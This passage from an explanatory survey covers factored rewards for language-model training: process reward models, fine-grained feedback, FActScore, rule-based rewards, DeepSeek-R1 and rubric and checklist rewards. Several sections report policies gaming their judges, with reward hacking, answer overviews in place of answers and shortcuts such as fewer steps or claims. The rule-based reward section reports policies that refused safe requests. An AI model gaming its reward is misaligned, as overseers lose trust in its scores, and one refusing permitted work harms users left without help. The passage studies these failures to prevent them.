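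Lower ratings could also mean that people had accepted bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. People found the flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so help didn't make people much more likely to accept bad critiques.

Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, which was useful because Ought's judges had often failed to notice missing evidence. But the model could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why, and a judge who relies on critiques will miss those flaws. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them was shrinking in larger models.

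The model learned to write critiques by imitating people, and people still gave the final verdicts. In this study, nobody trained a policy on the improved ratings. Later work used one model to both critique and judge. GenPRM, described in *PRO-Step* (2026), writes out its reasons before it labels a reasoning step as correct or incorrect.

### Ought supervises the process

Ought itself moved away from judging finished answers. Its 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based, and Ought committed to the process-based end. An outcome-based system learns from results, such as whether patients were happy years after surgery, while a process-based system follows steps that people can understand and check, such as finding the relevant trials and comparing their complication rates.

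Ought again broke the task into small steps, as it had before 2019, but language models now did them. People chose the steps and could inspect each one. Ought mainly used this approach to combine models, not to train one on the verdicts. It released a software library for combining models and built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought has since spun off Elicit as an independent company with $9 million in venture funding.

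### Scoring each step

OpenAI turned the supervision of steps into a score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people read maths solutions by a model based on GPT-4 and label each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A *process reward model* then learned to predict the labels. For each step $t$, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the step is correct. The score for a solution with $T$ steps is

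$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

This is the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. One of the problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The table shows a correct solution and one that contains a mistake, with invented probabilities.

| Correct solution | Probability | Solution with a mistake | Probability |
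|---|---|---|---|
| $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | 0.99 | $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | 0.99 |
| $5x = 2(3x-7)$ | 0.98 | $5x = 2(3x-7)$ | 0.98 |
| $5x = 6x-14$ | 0.97 | $5x = 6x-7$ | 0.10 |
| $x = 14$ | 0.98 | $x = 7$ | 0.96 |
| **Product** | **0.92** | **Product** | **0.09** |
| **Average** | **0.98** | **Average** | **0.76** |

One bad step sharply lowers the product of the step probabilities but has less effect on their average. But the product also penalises length. If every step has a probability of 0.99, a five-step solution scores 0.95 and a 30-step solution scores 0.74.

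Lightman and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to pick from up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The solution it picked was correct 78.2% of the time, better than a majority vote or a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the first model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

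The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training small reward models on identical solutions labeled by the large process reward model. Step labels worked better at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two kinds of feedback, but on easier, grade-school problems.

Lightman and colleagues used the judge to choose the best of many solutions, but didn't train the model that wrote them. This is an easier test of a judge than reinforcement learning, because the model can't adapt to the judge's mistakes.

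Later researchers looked for cheaper labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, in which a model starts from a partial solution and finishes it $N$ times. The latest step earns the share of attempts that reach the known answer $v^*$:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v_i = v^*]$$

Here $v_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step earns 0.75. This method replaces the human labels, but it needs a known final answer, so it can't score advice about eye surgery. It also measures whether the model can finish from a given point, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. A mistaken step will get a high score if the model repairs the mistake later.

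Researchers have since extended step scoring to medicine and, in *BioPRM* (2026), to laboratory protocols in biology. But according to *PRO-Step*, most work still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that even in maths, process reward models often failed on problems harder than their training problems, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

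### Scoring each sentence for each kind of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did train a policy on verdicts about parts of an answer. Their lead author is Zeqiu Wu, not the Jeff Wu who led the book project. People read answers to factual questions and marked three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which the researchers scored for each part of a sentence;
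- false or unverifiable facts, which they scored for each sentence;
- missing information, which they scored for the whole answer.

A separate reward model learned to detect each kind. During training, the policy receives a reward at the end of each segment instead of only at the end of the answer. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

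where

- $k$ is the kind of error, and $K$ is the number of kinds;
- $j$ is the segment, and $L_k$ is the number of segments for error kind $k$;
- $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token, so the reward arrives only there;
- $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the reward model's verdict on the segment;
- $w_k$ is the weight for that kind of error;
- the last term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, with $a_t$ the token and $s_t$ the text before it.

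For relevance and facts, the verdict was +1 if the segment had no error and −1 if it had one. The usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

Suppose someone asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence says that it takes longer, which the reward model marks as relevant but false, so the sentence gets a reward of $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. The second sentence says that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, which is relevant and true. It gets $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, plus 0.3 if the completeness model gives the whole answer a score of 1. A single overall reward would make both sentences more likely or both less likely.

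#### Why the location matters

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. If $P_j$ is the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences, the reward for sentence $j$ is $P_{j-1} - P_j$. Adding up the rewards for $L$ sentences gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}(P_{j-1} - P_j) = P_0 - P_L$$

For example, if toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 over three sentences, the rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, which sum to −0.6. The comparison method gave a single reward of $1 - P_L$, or 0.4, at the end. The two totals always differ by a constant, so both methods rank complete texts the same way, but only the sentence rewards give the policy information about where the toxicity appeared.

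Training with sentence rewards reduced toxicity much more than training with a single reward, but it required more calls to the toxicity program. The researchers sampled four texts per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards.

#### Competing rewards

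People compared the new policy's answers to the factual questions with those of a policy trained on overall preferences. They preferred the new policy's answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The lead is modest, but the other policy had been trained on this same kind of judgment. Both kinds of feedback took people about six minutes per question.

The narrower judgements were also easier to learn. The completeness model predicted people's comparisons 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model was right 57.2% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The two accuracies come from different sets of comparisons, so the gap only roughly indicates how much easier the narrower judgements were to learn.

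The rewards competed with each other, and each kept the policy from exploiting the others. Raising the weight on relevance made answers shorter and less complete. Removing the relevance reward altogether made them about three-quarters longer, because the policy copied large amounts of text from its sources. Without the reward for facts, the policy answered directly and made things up.

Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked whether a model such as GPT-4 could give this feedback instead of people. OpenAI did something similar the following year in its work on rule-based rewards.

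### Scoring each claim

A sentence can be partly true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of people mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore broke each biography into short statements that each contained one piece of information. If $A_y$ is the list of such claims in answer $y$, and $C$ is a source such as Wikipedia, the score is the share of claims that the source supports:

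$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

In their example, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10%. A rule that requires every claim to be right would give both a zero.

People judged the biographies first, at about $4 each, and gave ChatGPT's a score of 58%. A language model then split the text into claims and checked each one against retrieved passages. Its estimates of a model's overall score were within 2 percentage points of the human ones. The researchers used this method to score 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 with human judges.

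The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also assumes that every claim matters equally, so a claim about the risk of blindness counts as much as one about the clinic's opening hours.

FActScore doesn't penalise an answer for what it leaves out. An answer with 24 true claims out of 30 scores 0.8, while an answer with a single true claim scores 1. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate, so a model trained on this score could raise it by stopping early. The score also doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer.

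*FActScore* was a way to measure models, not to train them, but researchers soon began training on factuality scores. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) included a similar method as a baseline. It sampled ten answers to each prompt, scored them with a related measure called VeriScore, and formed 3,700 pairs of a better answer $y_c$ and a worse answer $y_r$. The policy then minimises

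$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each answer's score replaced by how much more likely training has made it. Minimising the loss makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

The pairs record which answer scored higher but not by how much, so 0.9 against 0.8 counts the same as 0.9 against 0.1. DPO also makes the whole better answer more likely, including its false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect ones in the worse answer. Scores can also be wrong, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several unreliable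 measures instead of relying on one.

### Parts of an answer or questions about the whole

A judge can split an answer into parts, such as steps, sentences or claims, and give a verdict on each. Or it can read the whole answer and judge it on several questions, such as whether medical advice mentions the risk of complications and whether it suits the patient. The two methods produce different training signals.

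Verdicts on parts can show where an answer went wrong, but they work badly for flaws that don't belong to any one part, such as a missing warning about thin corneas. The judge can instead be asked whether the answer as a whole includes the warning. However, a "no" then lowers the reward for the entire answer, including the parts that were fine.

The policy can also change the number of verdicts by writing more or fewer steps or claims. But when the designer sets the questions in advance, their number stays the same however long the answer is. The rule for combining the verdicts determines which shortcuts increase the reward.

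| What the judge assesses | How the verdicts combine | An easy way to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Multiply the probabilities | Write fewer steps |
| Each sentence, for each kind of error | Add up weighted verdicts | Write more true and relevant sentences |
| Each claim | Take the share supported | Make fewer and safer claims |
| Fixed questions about the whole answer | Add up weighted verdicts | Neglect whatever the questions don't cover |

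The two approaches can be combined. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues scored parts of the answer separately for relevance and factual accuracy, but scored completeness on the whole answer, because missing information doesn't belong to any one part.

### Rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked questions about the whole answer and used the results directly as a reward. Their work dealt with requests for harmful content. The model being trained was meant to refuse some requests briefly, respond gently to people at risk of self-harm, and help with harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

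People had been unreliable judges of this. Some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. In another case, a policy trained on human labels refused every safe request in the test. The labelled data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing a safe request was a mistake. The researchers had to add more bad refusals by hand.

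#### From propositions to a reward

Mu and colleagues broke up the desired behaviour into *propositions*, statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it expresses an inability to comply, and that it criticises the user's morals. They found that language models judged such narrow statements more accurately than they could rate an answer against a long policy. The reward takes shape in four steps:

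1. A language model reads the request and the answer, and gives the probability that each proposition is true.
2. Rules state which combinations are best. For a request that the policy should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above compliance.
3. A fitting procedure finds weights that reproduce this ranking.
4. The weighted sum is added to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned from people's preferences about helpfulness.

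The total reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the learned helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ is a probability from the judge and $w_i$ is its weight. Some $\phi_i$ are probabilities of individual propositions. Others are probabilities of categories such as "ideal", which the researchers computed by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling.

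The weights have to overcome any bad habits of the helpfulness score. For every pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the fitting procedure tries to reduce

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.5 and a judgmental one 0.8. The judge puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.05 for the polite refusal and 0.95 for the judgmental one. With a weight of −1 on that probability, the totals are 0.45 and −0.15. The ranking is now right, but the lead is only 0.6, so the loss is 0.4. With a weight of −1.5, the totals are 0.425 and −0.625, and the loss is zero.

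A language model wrote the answers used to fit the weights, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the judge's instructions. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. Around 300 prompts per type would have been enough.

#### Results

The researchers trained three policies with Proximal Policy Optimization. One used only the helpfulness data, one added human safety labels, and one added the rule-based reward. Team members then assessed the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. F1 combines the two percentages and is low if either one is low.

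| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The policy trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about one safe request in seven. The policy trained with rule-based rewards kept most of that safety and avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. The safety lead over the helpfulness-only policy looks small here, partly because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as safe, compared with 95.2% for rule-based rewards and 98.8% for human labels.

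The largest judge, a model about the size of GPT-4, got 93.6% of the propositions right, while the smallest got 43.8%, worse than guessing. Policies trained with weaker judges refused more safe requests. Setting the weights by hand instead of fitting them also generally led to more of these refusals.

Mu and colleagues chose safety, a task that divides easily into clear rules. They expected the method to be harder to apply to something like a good essay, and suggested using rules for simple points, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for coherence. In 2025, other researchers used yes-or-no questions for tasks well beyond safety in rubric training, which often uses a separate list of questions for each prompt.

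### DeepSeek-R1 and the return of the final answer

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek got strong results without breaking up the judgement. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, and GRPO assigned the credit. An answer earned a reward if a program found that its final maths answer was right or its code passed the tests. The only other reward was for using the required format. On problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

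DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they judged final answers or steps. It had observed that policies learned to exploit these models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward models took more computing power and complicated the process. Lightman and colleagues had shown that a step-level judge could pick good solutions, but they had not trained their policy against it.

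Later papers make similar criticisms. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using process reward models as the main reward, because a policy can learn to exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programs that check each step. This requires each step to have a formal description.

For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, which also had to handle open-ended requests, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models that gave each answer one overall score. To train the one for helpfulness, it had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because the judge might favour whichever came first. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and matched the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't learn to give longer answers higher scores.

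Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later revised to cover the model, argues that adding these rewards was feasible only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. Developers could now train for thousands of steps on maths and code, but they still lacked a reward they could use for that long without reward hacking on questions whose answers no program could check.

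## 2025: checklists and rubrics as rewards

In 2025, two groups of researchers gave the judge a list of criteria for each prompt, instead of using a single overall score as DeepSeek had for helpfulness. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, called their lists rubrics and used them to train a model to answer questions in medicine and science. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues called theirs checklists and used them to train a model to follow everyday instructions (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, 2025).

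### From a prompt to a reward

Training with rubrics usually has five steps:

1. Someone writes a rubric for the prompt. This can be an expert, or a language model that sees the prompt and a *reference answer*, a good answer from an expert or a stronger model.
2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge model checks each answer against the criteria.
4. A rule turns the verdicts into one reward.
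5. The training algorithm, such as GRPO, makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Developers write the rubrics before training and can reuse them whenever the same prompt comes up.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but correcting all of the acidity at once is risky, so the reference answer is about 150. The rubric's seven criteria include applying the formula correctly, recommending about 150, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the acidity at first.

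A judge can look for the number 150 without knowing any medicine, because the rubric already contains the medical expertise. The rubric's author got that expertise from the reference answer.

#### The weighted sum

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the total weight:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

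Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and *pitfalls*, which are common mistakes, 0.9. They phrase each pitfall as something to avoid, so an answer gets the 0.9 if it doesn't make the mistake.

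Suppose an answer to the eye surgery question tells the patient to get their corneas measured, explains the risks and describes the recovery. But it ignores the cost and promises perfect vision. With an invented rubric and these weights, it scores as follows:

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to have a doctor measure their corneas first | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
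| Explains the risk of complications | Important | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Compares the long-term costs | Important | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Says how long recovery takes | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Avoids promising perfect vision | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3.6** | | **2.0** |

The reward is 2.0/3.6, or 0.56. Without the promise it would have been 2.9/3.6, or 0.81, so the mistake costs the answer 0.25.

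A designer could also make the penalty explicit by giving "promises perfect vision" a weight of −0.9 and dividing by the 2.7 points available for the other criteria. The answer would then score 0.41 with the promise and 0.74 without it. The two versions rank answers the same way because their scores differ only by a constant and a scale factor. GRPO removes both when it rescales the rewards in each group. For the same reason, dividing by the total weight makes almost no difference under GRPO, though it matters for algorithms that don't rescale each group.

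The weighted sum penalizes an answer too little for missing an essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tell the rubric writer that such an answer is invalid. But an answer that meets every criterion in the table except the cornea check scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72, which is higher than the score of the answer that included the check. Each essential criterion counts for even less in a longer rubric. In an average medical rubric, with 7.5 criteria in the usual mix of categories, one essential criterion carries about 18% of the weight. Other ways of combining the verdicts can increase the penalty for missing one.

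Rubrics can describe several levels of performance for each criterion instead of using yes-or-no questions. This is a middle ground between binary checklists and written critiques. According to Shan and Shao, checklists are easy to combine but coarse, while critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

#### One score for the whole list

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit aggregation*, and the weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. With implicit aggregation, nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat a missing cornea check as disqualifying. Implicit aggregation also takes one judgement per answer instead of one per criterion.

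With this method, however, developers can't see which criteria lowered the score, or whether the judge weighed them the same way each time. It is also only partly factored evaluation, because the rubric breaks up the standard for a good answer but the judge still forms one overall impression.

### Rubrics for medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the science ones, both with access to reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

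They compared five rewards:

- **Direct rating:** the judge sees the prompt and the answer, and rates the answer from 1 to 10.
- **Reference rating:** the judge also sees the reference answer.
- **Generic criteria:** the judge checks the same four points for every prompt, namely whether the answer is accurate, complete, concise and helpful.
- **Rubric with a weighted sum:** the judge checks each of the prompt's own criteria.
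- **Rubric with one score:** the judge sees the prompt's own criteria and rates the whole answer from 1 to 10.

They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which doctors wrote the scoring criteria, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentages from a third-party summary of the paper that Gunjal and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

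| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| Direct rating | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Reference rating | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Generic criteria | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Rubric with a weighted sum | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Rubric with one score | 31.2 | 37.6 |

Gunjal and colleagues claim relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over direct rating. The scores in the table give 22% and 8%, so the exact size of the HealthBench gain is uncertain.

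Direct rating is also a weak baseline, because its judge never benefits from the reference answer. Reference rating is a fairer comparison, and the rubric with one score beats it by 2.3 points on HealthBench and 1.1 on GPQA-Diamond. The weighted sum beats it by less than a point on each.

The generic criteria did much worse than a single overall rating, so breaking up a judgement doesn't help unless the questions suit the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues argue that this happened because general criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes people usually make on it. The scoring may have made this worse. Four equally weighted yes-or-no checks allow only five different rewards, so many of the 16 answers in a group probably tied.

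HealthBench is a favourable test for rubrics because it also scores answers against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to exploit its biases would have scored higher in testing too. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because its questions have known answers, but the gains there were small.

#### What the reference answer contributes

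In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The model trained with direct rating scored 23.9%, and the one trained with reference rating scored 31.7%. Training with rubrics written by a model that saw the reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from training with the doctors' own rubrics.

Rubrics written without the reference answers still reached 32.0%, eight points above direct rating. This is stronger evidence for listing criteria than the main comparison, since neither judge had help from a reference answer. Knowledge that a strong rubric writer had and the judge lacked probably explains little of the gain, because the score was still 31.9% when a model with only 7 billion parameters wrote the rubrics.

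Details of the rubric's design mattered less. A model trained on complete rubrics scored 37.2%, and leaving out the pitfalls gave the same score. Leaving out the category labels gave 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. None of these differences is large compared with the noise. The complete rubrics appear to be the same set-up that scored 35.9% in the other comparison, so rerunning it may have changed the score by more than a point.

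Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because a model has difficulty predicting the mistakes that matter most. Inconsistent wording may have contributed. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes the mistake itself (the answer "does not mention" the risks of correcting the acidity too fast), while a pitfall in one of the science rubrics describes avoiding a mistake (the answer must not make a certain false assumption). If a judge gives credit for every statement that is true of the answer, it will reward the omission in the first case and the correct behaviour in the second.

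### Checklists for everyday instructions

Viswanathan and colleagues wanted a method that worked for any instruction, including those with no reference answer. Their checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, and an answer is acceptable only if it gets a "yes" on every question.

The paper compares two ways of writing the checklists. In the direct method, a language model reads the instruction and extracts the requirements. In the other, four small models first write answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists all the ways an answer could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. In a manual check of 50 instructions, the failure-based lists were better overall for 56% and the direct ones for 38%. The main advantage of the failure-based lists was that each question covered only one point.

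#### When a program helps the judge

The same 72-billion-parameter model judges the answers. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each checklist question, and does this 25 times so that the average is less noisy.

Language models are bad at some simple checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, the model writes a short program, but only if it is highly confident that code can answer the question exactly. The final score for the question is the average of the program's result, which is either 0 or 100, and the judge's score.

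Programs make mistakes too, so the program doesn't replace the judge. For one prompt, which asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the program gave 100 to both a correct answer and a jumble of words and symbols from several languages. The judge, using the checklist, gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

#### Learning from pairs

Viswanathan and colleagues used the checklist scores to prepare data for DPO, rather than as a reward during online training. They had the starting model write two answers to each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, and took the weighted average of the scores for each answer. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained on these.

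As usual with DPO, training didn't account for how much better the preferred answer was. The policy also didn't learn from the judge's scores of new answers over many rounds, as it would with GRPO.

Even so, early versions of the method showed signs of reward hacking. The trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the researchers added one item, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. It required the answer to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material, and use a tone that suited the context.

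#### Results

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet specific requirements, such as a word limit or a style. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models trained on preferences. The trained models in the table all used DPO and differ only in the source of the preferences.

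| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source that improved every score. On FollowBench, the share of answers that met all their requirements rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Checklists from the direct method raised it only to 72.8%. The largest improvement was on requirements about content, such as taking inflation into account in an economic forecast. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists lead the model to attend to the whole instruction.

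The paper's title is still too strong. Skywork did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for answer length reduces Skywork's AlpacaEval lead from 8.6 points to 4.4, which suggests that longer answers account for about half of it. Checklists also worked less well on a model that had only learned to imitate conversations. That model's FollowBench score fell from 68.4 to 67.5 after training, though it rose to 70.2 when the researchers left out the programs.

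Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, mostly because it used 25 scores for each question. Using five scores cut the time to 40 hours and kept most of the gains, but made the improvement on FollowBench less consistent.

### Judging with and without a list

Viswanathan and colleagues compared a judge that used a checklist with the same model judging without one. Both judges had nearly identical prompts and gave 25 scores per answer. Training with the checklist raised all five benchmark scores, while training on the preferences of the judge without one lowered all five, although the drop on Arena-Hard was tiny.

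The Spanish translation shows one reason. Without the checklist, the judge gave the jumbled answer 100, the same score as the correct one. With separate questions about the language and the accuracy of the translation, the judge could tell the two answers apart.

The comparison is imperfect because the checklist version also had programs and an extra item about addressing the request directly, and the model that wrote the lists had seen examples of weak answers. But the programs explain only part of the gain. Without them, 73.8% of FollowBench answers met all their requirements, compared with 71.4% before training and 75.3% with the full method.

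Gunjal and colleagues tested more directly whether a rubric helps a judge agree with experts. They took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts with answers that doctors had approved, and had a model make each answer worse, for example by removing a safety warning or making the advice vaguer. People checked that the altered answers were worse. Judges of several sizes then scored both versions of each answer, with and without a rubric. The rubric made every judge more likely to score the approved answer higher, and helped the smaller judges most.

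A rubric based on an approved answer will favour that answer, so rubrics written without a reference are a better test. They also beat plain ratings, but by a smaller margin. The test only covers flaws that a model introduced on purpose, which may be easier to spot than the flaws a policy learns when it trains against the judge.

The advantage for small judges also appeared in training, but less clearly. The table gives the scores of medical policies trained with different judges.

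| Judge | With plain ratings | With rubrics | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest judge gained 4.7 points from the rubrics, but the next smallest gained only 0.1. With rubrics, the 7-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy than the two larger Qwen judges, though that difference is probably noise. Rubrics may make small judges more usable, but one large gain isn't enough to show that the benefit depends on the judge's size.

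Other work on evaluation is consistent with the failure of the four generic criteria. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations whose developers found that rubrics for each prompt increased agreement between model judges and human experts. Gunjal and colleagues cite a study in which model graders were more accurate and consistent when given a rubric for the specific question than when given a general checklist.

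Agreement with people is an imperfect guide to how well a judge works in training. Viswanathan and colleagues ran their checklist judge on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. The checklist judge was right 80.7% of the time on the harder conversations, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, and 71.4% of the time on safety questions, compared with 93.0%. Skywork scored higher on both, but training on its preferences made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench.

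### Fixed lists and Ought's trees

A rubric is much simpler than the procedure Ought tested in 2019, in which judges chose subquestions after reading the competing answers. The rubric's writer chooses all the questions before the policy writes anything, and a formula or a single judge combines the verdicts.

Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence, and fixed questions help with this problem. A rubric turns a likely omission into a question, such as whether the advice mentions corneas. But if the rubric's writer forgets corneas, no later question will cover them, whereas a judge in Ought's procedure could still have asked about them after reading the answers.

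The bigger difference is where the expertise comes from. Ought wanted to judge answers when nobody involved could be trusted to know the right one. Most of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics depend on a good answer that someone has already written, so they work more like a flexible answer key. This is useful for medical questions that doctors can answer, but less useful for questions that no expert can answer yet, because nobody could write the reference answer. Viswanathan and colleagues don't need a reference answer, but their judge still has to settle each question without help from competing experts.

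#### A rubric with thousands of leaves

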